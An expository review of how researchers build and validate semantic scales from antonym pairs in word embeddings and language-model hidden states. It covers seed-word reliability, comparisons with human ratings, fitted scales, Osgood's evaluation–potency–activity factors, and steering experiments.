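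In a more relevant test, three annotators saw ten antonym pairs for each of 100 words and picked the five that described the word best. Five of the pairs were those with the largest POLAR coordinates for the word, and the other five were drawn at random from the lower half of the ranking. The annotators' top choice was one of POLAR's five in 88% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. For "phone", POLAR's five included mobile–stationary and ear–eye, but also dumb–philosophical. The researchers ranked the pairs without regard to the coordinates' signs, so the test shows that a scale was relevant to a word, but not that the word was at the correct end.

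### Choosing the axes before training

All these methods work on a finished embedding. The alternative is to decide what certain axes should mean before training. Şenel and colleagues did this by adding a term to GloVe's loss. For a word listed for an axis, with value x on that axis, the term is ½e^(−2x) up to x = 0.5 and 1/(4ex) beyond it. The term falls as x grows, so training pushes listed words towards positive values, strongly at first and then more gently. Related words that aren't on the list move in the same direction, because the rest of the loss keeps words with similar contexts close together. In *Interpretable Word Embeddings via Informative Priors*, Hurtado Bodell, Arvidsson and Magnusson pursue the same aim by building prior assumptions about chosen words into a probabilistic embedding.

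Imposed axes are convenient for someone who will use the same concepts many times, but changing a word list requires retraining on the original text. A scale of opposites takes seconds to compute, so it is easy to try other seed words. Each axis of the kind Şenel and colleagues train represents a category, such as words about motion, and has no opposite concept at its low end.

The two approaches also provide different evidence. If "tiger" is on the list for a danger axis, its high value there reflects the researcher's choice at least as much as the text. Only the values of unlisted words are evidence of what the text contributed. Seed words have the same problem on a scale because they help define it, but they don't affect other words' vectors.

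### Scales for words in context

Word2vec and GloVe give "green" one vector for all its senses. Transformers give each occurrence of a word its own vector, so a researcher can choose sentences in which a seed word has the intended meaning. Lucy and colleagues did this with BERT. For each adjective, they collected up to 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, hid the adjective, and had BERT predict the missing word. They discarded sentences in which the adjective's antonyms were more probable than its synonyms and kept the 100 in which the synonyms were most probable. A sentence such as "The house was ___" would be little use for a beautiful–ugly scale, because both words fit the blank.

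They started from 723 scales. To check each one, they left out one adjective at a time, rebuilt the scale from the others, and computed the cosine between the omitted adjective and the new scale. They counted a scale as consistent if the omitted words from each end were, on average, on the correct side.

| | average cosine towards the correct end | consistent scales |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GloVe | 0.101 | 503 |
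| BERT, random sentences | 0.084 | 393 |
| BERT, random sentences, standardised | 0.111 | 468 |
| BERT, selected sentences | 0.101 | 436 |
| BERT, selected sentences, standardised | 0.133 | 512 |

Standardising means subtracting each coordinate's average and dividing by its standard deviation. This probably helps by stopping a few outlier coordinates from dominating the cosines. Without standardising, BERT produced fewer consistent scales than GloVe, so a newer model does not automatically give better scales. With standardising and the selected sentences, BERT produced only nine more consistent scales than GloVe, but the omitted words were farther towards the correct end of BERT's scales.

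Even with the best method, about 30% of the scales failed to meet a low standard. The worst GloVe scales included east–west and left-handed–right-handed. The two words in such pairs appear in nearly the same contexts, so text alone may not be enough to distinguish them.

A consistent scale can still mislead someone who takes its scores literally. For example, health occupations scored towards "unhealthy" because doctors and nurses work with sick people. The scale measures a word's associations, which may not be qualities of the thing the word names.

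### How a bad seed shows itself

The leave-one-out test finds seeds that don't fit with the others on their side. "Forging better axes" (Boutyline and Johnston, 2023) proposes a test for pairs, PairDir, based on how parallel the differences between their word vectors are. In the soft–hard example from text2map, soft–hard itself scores 0.30, softest–hardest 0.26 and mushy–solid 0.11, but delicate–dense scores −0.004. The direction from "delicate" to "dense" is therefore almost unrelated to those of the other seven pairs.

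To replace "delicate", Boutyline and Johnston tried about 100,000 words as partners for "dense", then searched the 100 with the highest PairDir scores for one that fitted the concept. In a test of 100 random words with text2map, "vomitous" scored best, which shows why human judgement is essential at this step.

PairDir also gives higher scores to pairs that repeat each other. The three highest scores in the example belong to soft–hard, softer–harder and softest–hardest, which are forms of the same two words. Removing every low-scoring pair could leave a very consistent scale that covers only a narrow part of the concept.

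A more recent test, from *A Simulation-Based Slope Metric for Anchor List Reliability in Word Embedding Spaces* (2026), uses artificial documents. The first ones consist mostly of seed words, and later ones contain a growing share of other words. The test measures how strongly the documents' similarity to the scale depends on their share of seed words.

All three tests measure whether the seed words are consistent with one another, so they can't show that the scale has the right name. A list of words for wealth and poverty would get the same results if someone labelled it "education".

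### When different seeds give different answers

Many researchers reuse seed words from earlier work. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno collected 178 seed sets from 18 widely cited papers on bias, 7 of which had reused existing sets. Some sets contained the association they were meant to measure. One list for domestic work included "mom" and "mum", so it would link women to housework even if the text did not.

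To see how much the choice of word list matters, Antoniak and Mimno imagined a scholar asking whether reviews of romance novels portray women more negatively than reviews of history books and biographies. They took several published lists of words for women and measured their similarity to a set of unpleasant words. The lists gave similar results in the romance reviews but widely varying results in the history and biography reviews, so the answer to the scholar's question depended on the list.

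A pair of seed sets works less well when the two sets are too similar. If their averages almost coincide, the difference between them is short and mostly noise. In artificial pairs from Wikipedia text, the similarity of the two sets correlated at −0.67 with the share of variance that the first component explained. In an extreme case, published lists of Black and White surnames both contained "Harris", and the resulting scale hardly separated the two lists.

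Van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, repeated the study with their own code because the original code was not public. They confirmed most of the results, including the wide variation between lists of words for women. They also found that shuffled pairs sometimes had a stronger first component than the original pairs. The link between similar ends and a weak first component held for Wikipedia and the *New York Times*, but it was absent or slightly reversed in both sets of book reviews. Similar ends are therefore a warning sign, but how much they matter depends on the text.

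Subtracting one end of a scale from the other assumes that the two ends are symmetrical and equally informative, an assumption that *Whose Centre Holds?* (2026) questions. The assumption is doubtful for race if writers mention race mainly when a person isn't white. A score of zero means only that a word has equal dot products with the averages of the two ends, not that the word is neutral.

### Training runs and scoring rules

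Scores can also change when an embedding is retrained on the same text. Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, trained 32 embeddings for each combination of three text collections and two algorithms, changing only the random starting values. They scored words with 23 gender pairs and measured agreement between runs by the intraclass correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement. Most words had values above 0.6, which the researchers considered acceptable. In one Wikipedia embedding, values below 0.5 were rare, but they were about ten times as common in the full vocabulary (0.1%) as among the 10,000 most frequent English words (0.01%).

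This is encouraging for scales, but it covers only one source of variation. Antoniak and Mimno found in *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities* that adding or removing particular documents can substantially change the distances between words, especially in small collections. They recommend training on several random resamples of the documents and averaging the results. The spread between resamples also shows which differences in score are too small to interpret.

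Du and colleagues found less agreement between scoring rules. They compared three:

- the difference between a word's cosines with the two seed words
- the dot product with the seed words' difference, scaled to length 1
- the share of the word's 100 nearest neighbours that lean masculine, minus the share that lean feminine

If all word vectors have length 1, the first score is w·(m − f) and the second is that number divided by |m − f|. For a single pair, both put words in the same order, but with several pairs, the two scores weight the pairs differently. When the vectors have different lengths, the order can differ even for one pair, as it did for the horse and the tiger.

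Across words, the correlations between the three rules ranged from 0.84 to 0.92. The intraclass correlation, which also depends on how widely each rule spreads its scores, was low for most words and most gender pairs. The rules therefore rank words in a similar order, but the size of a score under one rule is a poor guide to its size under another. A study that compares scores between two embeddings should use the same rule and seed words for both.

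## Checking a scale against human ratings

Even when its seed words are consistent with one another, a scale may measure something other than the property it is named after. To check whether a small–large scale measures size, researchers compare its scores with people's ratings of how large things are. Grand, Blank and colleagues made this comparison for many properties and kinds of things in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features* (2022), and later studies have reused their ratings as a standard test.

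### How the study worked

Grand and colleagues chose nine categories: animals, clothing, professions, weather, sports, mythological creatures, world cities, US states and first names. Most had 50 words, and the smallest, animals, had 34. They also chose 17 features, such as size, danger, wealth and religiosity. Not every feature suits every category. Sports, for example, have no size. The researchers picked 45 sensible pairings and also asked 50 people which features they would use to describe each category. Together, these gave 56 pairings. The researchers dropped four, including clothing by size, because raters hardly agreed with one another on them, which left 52.

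For each pairing, 25 people rated every word on a slider from 0 to 100. The ends of the slider were labelled with the seed words, such as "small, little or tiny" and "large, big or huge", so the human scale and the embedding scale were defined in nearly the same way. Because some people use more of a slider than others, the researchers standardised each person's ratings before averaging across people.

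The word embeddings were 300-dimensional GloVe vectors trained on 42 billion words of web text. Each scale had three seed words at each end, which gives nine differences between the vector of a high word and that of a low word. The scale was the average of these nine differences. A typical difference had a cosine of 0.53 with the average of the other eight, and about 0.10 with the scale for another feature. The 0.53 is a slight overestimate of how consistent the seed words are, because each difference shares a seed word with four of the other eight.

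The ratings played no part in building the scales, so any agreement between the two must come from the embedding and the choice of seeds.

### Two measures of agreement

Suppose people rate five animals for size, and a scale gives them these scores:

| | average rating | score on the scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| mouse | 5 | −2 |
| dog | 30 | 0 |
| tiger | 60 | 1 |
| horse | 70 | −1 |
| elephant | 95 | 2 |

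The Pearson correlation between the two columns is 0.77. *Pairwise order consistency* is the share of word pairs that the scale and the raters put in the same order. Five words make ten pairs. The scale wrongly places the horse below both the dog and the tiger, but the other eight pairs are correct, so the consistency is 80%. A random order would average 50%. Doubling the share and subtracting 1 gives Kendall's τ, which is 0.6 here.

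The correlation depends on how far apart the words are, so one extreme word can dominate it. Order consistency ignores these distances, but extreme words still raise it because they are easy to place. In this example, seven of the eight correct pairs include the mouse or the elephant. Without those two animals, only one of the three remaining pairs is correct, and the correlation is −0.24.

Pairs that share a word aren't independent, just as in a table of distances. With 50 words, the share of pairs that an unrelated scale puts in the same order as the ratings would typically be about five percentage points above or below 50%. Grand and colleagues therefore shuffled the words 10,000 times to see what chance would produce, and corrected for running 52 tests.

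### What they found

The median correlation was 0.47, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.38 to 0.55, and the median order consistency was 65%. On both measures, 32 of the 52 pairings did significantly better than chance. The correlations ranged from 0.94 for names by gender to −0.15 for cities by cost.

| feature | correlation with the ratings in each category |
| --- | --- |
| gender | names 0.94, professions 0.92, sports 0.85, mythological creatures 0.82, clothing 0.81, animals 0.70 |
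| danger | weather 0.79, mythological creatures 0.72, cities 0.71, animals 0.60, professions 0.45, sports 0.38 |
| intelligence | names 0.65, sports 0.61, professions 0.47, cities 0.18, states 0.11, animals 0.08 |
| size | mythological creatures 0.70, animals 0.67, states 0.35, cities 0.14 |
| wealth | names 0.53, professions 0.53, states 0.52, sports 0.43, clothing 0.37 |
| cost | states 0.02, clothing −0.09, cities −0.15 |

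Gender was by far the easiest feature, but it doesn't account for the overall result, because the median correlation for the other 46 pairings is still 0.44. The correlation of 0.94 for names is also partly due to the word list, which contained 20 common male names, 20 common female names and 10 names used for both. A scale only had to separate the two large groups to get a high correlation.

A scale that works for one category can fail for another. For example, the size scale that orders animals fairly well orders cities poorly. A test on animals alone therefore doesn't show that GloVe records size in general.

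### The noise ceiling

If raters disagree, even a perfect scale can't match their ratings exactly. The *noise ceiling* is the best score a method could reach given this disagreement. To estimate it, Grand and colleagues split the raters for each pairing in half and compared the two halves' average ratings. The median correlation between the halves was 0.94, and the median order consistency was 88%.

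Dividing each pairing's score by its own ceiling raised the median correlation from 0.47 to 0.52 and the median order consistency from 65% to 74%.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that one set of numbers explains in another, and 0.52² is about 0.27. In a typical pairing, the scale explains about 27% of the non-noise variation in the ratings. The other 73% consists of differences between words that raters agree on but the scale doesn't capture.

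The adjusted order consistency of 74% is easier to misread because dividing by 88% also raises the chance level from 50% to 57%. Measuring from chance is clearer. The unadjusted consistency is 15 points above the 50% chance level, or about 39% of the 38 points between chance and 88%.

The adjusted correlation is also slightly too high. When one half of the raters is compared with the other, both sets of ratings contain noise, but a scale's scores contain no rater noise. A perfect scale could therefore reach a correlation of at least 0.97 with the average of all the raters, so the correlation needed less adjustment than it received.

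### One end, extreme words and other embeddings

Grand and colleagues tested whether a scale needs both ends by projecting the words onto the average of the seeds at one end only. The median correlation fell to 0.06 and the median order consistency to 53%. Even choosing the end that better matched the ratings for each pairing gave worse results than using both ends. Measuring each word's distance from one end gave even worse results. These results support subtracting one end from the other.

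The scales also carry information about words less extreme than "whale" and "mouse", at least in pairings where they worked to begin with. For the 32 successful pairings, the researchers removed the highest- and lowest-rated words, two at a time, until ten were gone. The median correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.47, and order consistency from 73% to 66%. The raters also agreed less about the remaining words, with the correlation between halves of the group falling from 0.95 to 0.90. A statistical test found no evidence that the scales' performance had fallen more than the raters' agreement.

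With the same seed words, the median correlation was 0.41 for fastText, 0.33 for word2vec, 0.42 for BERT and 0.26 for ELMo, an older model that, like BERT, gives each occurrence of a word its own vector. GloVe's higher correlation doesn't prove that its algorithm is better, because the models were also trained on different texts. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) applies a similar check to large language models using the same 52 pairings, and *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) does so using 28 other scales.

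### Fitting a scale to the ratings

With ratings available, a program can also use some of them to find a better direction. Erk and Apidianaki (2024), in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, tried this on the ratings from Grand and colleagues. Write w for a word's vector and y for its average rating. The program looks for a direction f that makes

w·f = c·y + b

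as nearly true as possible for all the rated words, where c and b are constants that convert ratings into scores. It minimises the sum of the squared errors.

Erk and Apidianaki combined this with the seed words in two ways. They added a penalty that grows as the direction of f gets further from the one given by the seeds, and they treated the seeds as rated words, with ratings just beyond the highest and lowest real ones. To test the result, they divided the words of each pairing into five parts, fitted the scale on four and scored the fifth, repeating this until they had tested on every part.

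| share of pairs in the right order | GloVe | BERT | RoBERTa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| seeds only | 64% | 64% | 57% |
| ratings only | 54% | 51% | 51% |
| ratings and seed direction | 65% | 66% | 60% |
| ratings, seed direction and seeds as rated words | 80% | 71% | 69% |

Ordering the words by how common they are scored 58%, so ratings on their own were of no use here. The full combination beat the seeds in all 50 pairings that the researchers had not used for tuning. It helped most where the seeds did worst, raising the score by an average of 27 points in the fifth of pairings with the lowest seed scores and by less than 2 points in the fifth with the highest. For states rated by cost, the score rose from 46% to 83%. The combination gave no gain with GloVe on two larger sets of words rated for formality and complexity, where the seeds already scored 73% and 74%.

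### Why 80% is less than it seems

These percentages are not comparable with the 65% from Grand and colleagues. Erk and Apidianaki had small test sets, so to get more comparisons they also counted pairs of one test word and one training word. Out of 50 words, each test set has 10, which form 45 pairs with one another and 400 with the 40 training words. Most of the score therefore comes from pairs that include a word whose rating the program was trained on.

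Pairs of one training word and one test word are easier to order because the training words are already in the right places. A scale could order its training words perfectly but have no information about the test words and put them all in the middle. It would then order a test word that belongs in the middle correctly against every training word. It would order one that belongs at the top correctly against the lower half of the training words and incorrectly against the upper half. Averaged over all positions, it would order 75% of these pairs correctly.

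The errors also suggest a modest improvement over giving every word the average rating. On ratings standardised to have a variance of 1, the best GloVe method had a typical squared error of 0.7, compared with about 1 for the average rating.

Neu, Dillon and Erk (2025), in *Interpretable dimensions support an effect of agentivity and telicity on split intransitivity*, report both kinds of score and introduce another way to fit a scale. Instead of trying to match each rating, their method looks at pairs of words. If people rated word b higher than word a, the penalty for that pair is

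max(0, d − (score of b − score of a))

where d is a small margin. With a margin of 0.2, there is no penalty if b scores 0.5 above a. The penalty is 0.1 if b is only 0.1 above a, and 0.5 if b is 0.3 below. This method uses no seed words.

| | test words only | including pairs with training words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| seeds only | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| matching ratings, with seeds | 70.1% | 77.9% |
| ranking pairs, without seeds | 70.3% | 79.7% |

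Fitting to ratings therefore improves the order of new words by about 7 points, not 15 or more. The two fitting methods do equally well by this measure, and the ranking method's small lead comes from pairs that include training words. The ranking method's advantage is that it works without seeds, which the older method needs.

More ratings help. Neu and colleagues also fitted scales to ratings of 1,200 nouns for aspects of being alive, such as the ability to think or move. The scales put 76% to 81% of unseen pairs in the right order, and including training words changed the scores by less than one point. When there are far more training words than the 300 numbers in each vector, the program can no longer place every word exactly where it should be.

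### What a fitted scale can show

With a fitted scale, someone who has ratings for a thousand words can estimate ratings for many more, in the same units. Comparing a seed scale with a fitted one can also reveal bad seeds. In tests by Erk and Apidianaki, the seed scale placed "tights" and "stockings" too close to the wealthy end and rated bees and ants as too large. It also greatly overestimated the size of mammoths, perhaps because "mammoth" is also an adjective for anything huge.

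A fitted scale, however, is weaker evidence about the embedding than a scale made from opposite words. With so few words, a good fit on the training words is no evidence because the method can overfit. When Erk and Apidianaki assigned the ratings to the wrong words, their method still fitted every list perfectly.

Success on new words shows only that the vectors contain information from which a program can estimate the property after training on many of the ratings. The program can use anything that correlates with the property. For instance, a scale fitted to the cost of living in US states might pick out coastal states with large cities. A seed scale can't be fitted to such correlates, because six words determine it before anyone looks at the ratings. If it then orders 50 other words correctly, the step from "small" to "large" in the embedding must already resemble the step from small things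 to large ones.

Fitting a scale to a large set of ratings reduces the risk of overfitting. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) describes scales fitted to GloVe vectors with published ratings for 13,915 English words. The correlations were 0.73 for how pleasant a word is, 0.67 for how much control it suggests and 0.58 for how exciting it is. The regressions used 18 to 80 predictors, far too few to match that many ratings by chance. The correlations show that GloVe's vectors contain a good deal of information about emotion, but not that a scale built from a particular pair of opposites would capture it.

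### Why some scales fail although raters agree

In the study by Grand and colleagues, disagreement among raters explains little of the scales' failure to match human ratings. Across the 52 pairings, the correlation between order consistency and the raters' agreement was only 0.17, which could easily be chance. For example, people largely agree about which cities are expensive, but the scale still orders them incorrectly.

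A scale may match human ratings poorly because the words differ too little in the property. Joseph and Morgan (2020), in *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?*, asked 247 people to rate 57 kinds of people, such as doctors, toddlers and thugs, on 17 properties. They compared these ratings, along with three older sets, with scales from 12 published embeddings, using various seed words and scoring rules. The average correlation was 0.32. The choice of property affected accuracy more than the method of measuring it did. Scales were most accurate for properties on which the average ratings varied most from one kind of person to another, and the correlation between this variation and accuracy was 0.91.

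Joseph and Morgan also found that the scales placed the most extreme kinds of people almost perfectly but those near the middle much less reliably. So a property can seem well or badly recorded depending on which words are tested. The scales worked well for gender but mostly not for race, though Joseph and Morgan point out that a list with more racially stereotyped words and fewer gendered ones might have reversed this.

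The seed words may also be wrong for the category. The scale for animals by weight correlated at only 0.07 with human ratings, compared with 0.67 for size, although heavy animals are usually large. Words such as "light" and "heavy" also describe colours, meals and traffic, which may have interfered. Even seed words taken from the survey can work poorly. When Joseph and Morgan used the labels on the survey's slider as seeds for gender, the correlation was about 0.5 lower than with "he" and "she".

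Adjectives also mean different things in different categories, since a small vehicle is larger than most animals. In *Context Matters*, Iordan, Giallanza and colleagues (2019) therefore used examples as seeds instead of adjectives. Their size scale for animals ran from "bird", "rabbit" and "rat" to "lion", "giraffe" and "elephant", and they tested it on ten other animals. They did the same for ten vehicles, using 12 features for each category. Scales made from examples did clearly better than those made from adjectives on 18 of the 24 features and did worse on only one, how dangerous animals are.

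The gains were sometimes large. With vectors trained on all of Wikipedia, the correlation for the cost of vehicles rose from 0.48 to 0.92, and for their size from 0.33 to 0.81. But with only ten words, a correlation of 0.60 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.89, so the individual figures are unreliable even though most of them point the same way. Examples also differ in more than one property. The vehicle scale for size ran from things like skateboards to things like spaceships, which are also faster, heavier and more expensive, so it may predict size well among vehicles without isolating it.

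The training text also made a difference. For animal size, scales made from examples reached 0.93 with vectors trained only on Wikipedia articles about nature, but 0.60 with vectors trained on the whole encyclopedia, which has nearly 30 times as much text. Replacing half of the nature articles with articles about transport gave 0.65. Iordan and colleagues conclude that the subject of the training text can matter more than the amount.

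Sometimes the embedding may lack the information. Grand and colleagues suggest that people may describe some properties in too many different words, or rarely write about them. Carter, Keller and Hoffman (2025), in *Leveraging Context for Perceptual Prediction Using Word Embeddings*, trained a small neural network to predict ratings from word vectors, so their results don't depend on seed words or on a straight scale. Using word2vec vectors, the network explained 60% of the variance in how relevant shape is to concrete nouns (not which shape the things have), but only 2% of the variance in how bright or dark the things are. When they added abstract nouns, for which shape hardly matters, the figure for shape rose to 80%, another sign that these results depend heavily on the spread of the ratings.

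Text does contain some information about brightness. On a small set of nouns chosen because brightness matters to them, such as "charcoal" and "snow", the same method explained 59% of the variance in human ratings with vectors from the larger version of BERT and 9% with word2vec. A failure with one embedding may therefore be due more to that embedding than to what people write.

Finally, the ratings and the scale may measure different things. Neu and colleagues built a scale for how much a verb describes something an agent does, with seeds such as "think", "he" and "she" at one end and "affected" at the other. "Snore", "sneeze" and "stumble" scored fairly high on the scale, but people rated them low because they were asked whether the action was intentional. The scale seems to have measured whether a living being performs the action. It also predicted the verbs' grammar better than the ratings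 did, but this comparison favours the scale because the researchers had chosen its seeds to fit the same grammatical data. In such a case, the scale can still be meaningful despite the low agreement, but it needs a different name.

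## Measuring how scales relate to one another

Scales built from different pairs of opposites can be correlated. A word that scores as kind usually also scores as good, and people who rate something as strong tend to rate it as large. If an embedding matches human judgments of meaning, the same scales should be correlated in both the embedding and human ratings.

### Angles and correlations

The overlap between two scales can mean either the cosine of the angle between them, which depends only on their seed words, or the correlation between many words' scores on the two scales. Human ratings have no vectors, so only the correlation can be computed for them.

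The two measures can give different results. In the original animal table, the size and danger scales are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. But the four animals' sizes (−2, 1, 1, 2) and dangers (−1, −1, 2, 0) have a correlation of 0.41, mainly because the mouse is both small and harmless. The same two scales could have a correlation of zero or less for a different set of animals.

In general, if f and g are two scales of length 1, their cosine is fᵀg, while the covariance of the words' scores is

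fᵀΣg

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. The correlation equals the cosine for every pair of scales only if the words spread equally in all directions, as they do after whitening.

Noise in the seed words also makes scales look less related than they are. In the soft–hard example, the differences between paired words had an average cosine of 0.17 with one another, so a scale made from ten pairs has a cosine of about 0.82 with the direction they share. If two such scales have unrelated errors and a true cosine of 0.5, their measured cosine will be about 0.5 × 0.82² = 0.34. Researchers can check for this noise by building each scale twice, from separate halves of its examples, and comparing the two versions. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) reports cosines of at least 0.91 between most such versions, but only 0.45 to 0.84 for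 some directions derived from images.

### Evaluation, potency and activity

Psychologists studied the overlap between scales long before word embeddings existed, using Osgood's seven-point rating scales, known as the semantic differential. Osgood (1957), in *The Measurement of Meaning*, written with George Suci and Percy Tannenbaum, describes a study in which 100 students rated 20 concepts, such as "lady", "boulder" and "tornado", on 50 scales. The researchers correlated every scale with every other and applied factor analysis. Three factors were easy to name:

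| factor | typical scales | share of the total variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| evaluation | good–bad, beautiful–ugly, kind–cruel | 33.8% |
| potency | strong–weak, large–small, heavy–light | 7.6% |
| activity | fast–slow, active–passive | 6.2% |

To check that the factors did not depend on those 20 concepts, the researchers ran a second study without concepts. Forty other students saw pairs of scales and chose which ends went together. Given sharp–dull and relaxed–tense, for example, they chose whether "relaxed" or "tense" went better with "sharp". The scales' values on the evaluation factor correlated at 0.97 with those from the first study. The correlation was only 0.68 for activity and 0.45 for potency, even though the researchers had rotated the second solution to match the first as closely as possible.

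Later research on emotion uses similar dimensions under other names. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* explains that evaluation corresponds to valence (how pleasant something is), potency to dominance (how much power or control it suggests) and activity to arousal (how exciting it is).

### The same comparison in token embeddings

In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025), Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline looked for this structure in the input embeddings of language models. Their main results are for Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models showed similar but somewhat weaker patterns.

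The human ratings came from a survey by Boutyline and Johnston, in which 1,750 Americans rated 360 words. About 24 people rated each word on each scale. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline kept 28 of the 40 scales and the 301 words that are single tokens in the models. They built each scale from ten pairs of opposites and scored each word by its cosine similarity with the scale. The correlations between these scores and the human ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across scales.

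They then compared the overlaps between scales. The 28 scales form 378 pairs, each with a correlation in the survey and a cosine in the embedding. In the 12-billion-parameter model, many of the cosines were below 0.05, but many others were between 0.1 and 0.3. Across the pairs, the cosines correlated with the survey correlations at 0.76. When they used correlations between word scores instead of cosines, this figure was 0.82 for the survey's words and 0.73 for the model's whole vocabulary.

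The correlation of 0.76 depends partly on which end of each scale counts as positive, which is an arbitrary choice. Changing foolish–wise to wise–foolish reverses the signs of 27 cosines and 27 survey correlations. If a list contains scales facing both ways, agreement about the signs alone can produce a high correlation, even if the sizes of the overlaps match poorly. Reversing a scale doesn't change the result if the averages are not subtracted first. This measure is the sum of the products of each cosine and its matching survey correlation, divided by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares.

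Whitening the space before building the scales lowered their average correlation with human ratings by about 20%. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline conclude that the overlaps carry meaning, because whitening removes correlations between directions, and people's judgements rely on those correlations. But whitening also enlarges every direction along which words hardly vary. Many of those directions may contain mostly noise, which could lower the correlation with ratings even if the overlaps meant nothing. Since about 80% of the original correlation remained, most of the agreement with ratings doesn't depend on the uneven spread of the words.

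### From token embeddings to hidden states

A token's input vector is the same in every sentence, but the vectors that a model's layers produce, called hidden states, also reflect the context. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) repeated the comparison with hidden states from two Llama 3 models, with 3 and 70 billion parameters. They put each word into four prompts, such as "Tell me about" followed by the word, and averaged the hidden states over all tokens and prompts. This also works for words split into several tokens, so they could use all 360 words. They kept 32 scales. They took the hidden states from layers where preliminary tests had shown clear semantic structure, so other layers may show less of it.

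Both studies used principal component analysis to measure how much of the variation three components could capture. Applying it to the words' scores shows how far the scores rise and fall together. Kozlowski and Boutyline also applied it to the scales' vectors, which is a harder test because the choice of rated words doesn't affect the result.

| | token embeddings | hidden states |
| --- | --- | --- |
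| words and scales | 301 and 28 | 360 and 32 |
| correlation of scores with human ratings | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.3 to over 0.8 |
| variance of word scores in three components | 40% to 55% | over 70% |
| variance of scale vectors in three components | not reported | over 45% (3B model), over 33% (70B model) |
| three components' share if nothing overlapped | 10.7% | 9.4% |

### Where the second and third factors fail to match

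In both studies, the first component clearly represents evaluation. In the Gemma embeddings, good–bad had the strongest link to it at every model size.

The second component in Gemma is what Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline call vibrancy, rather than potency. Its strongest scales are blank–colorful and bland–savory, and it runs from words such as "plain" and "slow" to "spicy", "fiery" and "charming". It resembles a minor factor that Osgood and his co-authors found in a later study and called receptivity, whose scales included savory–tasteless, colorful–colorless and pungent–bland. Gemma's third component roughly matches activity, with excited–calm and fast–slow among its strongest scales.

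Even with human ratings, it is not entirely clear what to call the components. The scales most strongly linked to the survey's second component were passive–active and slow–fast, which suggests activity. But its most extreme words were "lazy" and "soft" at one end and "sword" and "army" at the other, which suggests power. The researchers based the name on these words and called the component potency.

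In the hidden states, the second and third components also matched the survey's poorly. Kozlowski and Boutyline therefore compared the two sets of three components as wholes, using canonical correlation analysis. This method finds the mixture of one set that correlates best with a mixture of the other, then the next best, then the third. They report high correlations for all three pairs. Because the method searches for agreement, it finds some even between unrelated sets. With 32 scales, two unrelated sets of three components would typically reach about 0.45 on the best pair, but much less on the third. High values on all three are therefore good evidence that the models and the survey share roughly the same three-dimensional subspace, although its individual axes need not be potency or activity in both.

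Studies of emotion words show a similar difference between the first component and the rest. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) applied an earlier analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Gemma 2 27B. The method averages a model's hidden states over stories about each of 171 emotions and finds the principal components of those averages. The first component correlated at 0.72 with human ratings of valence, and this held across layers and for smaller sets of emotions. The correlation for arousal was 0.67, but only in late layers and with all 171 emotions, so Hollowell did not count it as replicated. In the model's input embeddings, the correlations were 0.48 for valence and 0.18 for arousal.

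*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) compares 21 combinations of a model and a source of stories or images. The correlation with human ratings exceeded 0.8 in 14 combinations for valence and in 4 for arousal. Each correlation uses only six emotions, so the individual values are unreliable, but the difference between valence and arousal is large.

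### Moving a word along a scale

These correlations show that the arrangement of the scales resembles human judgement, but a model could contain that arrangement without using it. Both studies therefore changed a word's position and observed the model's answers.

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline asked Gemma questions such as whether it associated "winter" more with "kind" or "cruel", and recorded the probability of each answer. They then moved the vector for "winter" towards "beautiful" by 35% of its length, scaled it back to its original length, and asked again. They did this for every word and every combination of scales, using all ten pairs of opposites as possible answers and presenting each pair in both orders.

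Moving a word towards "beautiful" also made the model more likely to call it kind. Across pairs of scales, this side effect grew with the cosine between the two scales. In the smallest model, side effects averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs. The effects were smaller in the two larger models but followed the same pattern.

Kozlowski and Boutyline obtained the same pattern by adding a scale's direction to the hidden states at the two places where the word appears in the prompt. They left the other positions unchanged, so the added direction could influence the answer only through the model's representation of the word. The side effects were much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, but the effect on the intended scale was also about ten times smaller, so the weak side effects are not evidence that the scales are more separate in the larger model.

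A simple calculation explains why the angle matters. Suppose the model's answer about kindness depends on the dot product w·g, where w is the word's vector and g is the kind–cruel scale. Moving the word a distance a along the beautiful–ugly scale f changes this to

(w + af)·g = w·g + a(f·g)

so the side effect is a times the cosine between the scales. If the cosine is 0.3, moving a word one unit towards "beautiful" also moves it 0.3 units towards "kind".

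The experiments add to the correlations by showing that positions along these scales influence the model's answers, at least approximately as the formula predicts. They don't show that the overlap between two scales has a meaning, because the formula holds for any direction f, including one with no name. For example, in *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) used pairs of contrasting examples to build a direction that makes Qwen3-14B more likely to stick to the truth instead of agreeing with the user. They built 320 more directions by reversing randomly chosen pairs before averaging. Most of these had no clear interpretation, but their effects on the model's answers closely followed their cosines with the original direction (rank correlation 0.94).

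### How much three components can show

Three components hold a large share of the variance, from which Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline infer that a great deal of semantic information is low-dimensional. This inference depends on the choice of scales. The small Llama model's hidden states have 3,072 dimensions, and 32 scales can span at most 32 of them. The three components summarise those 32 scales and give no information about properties that have no scale.

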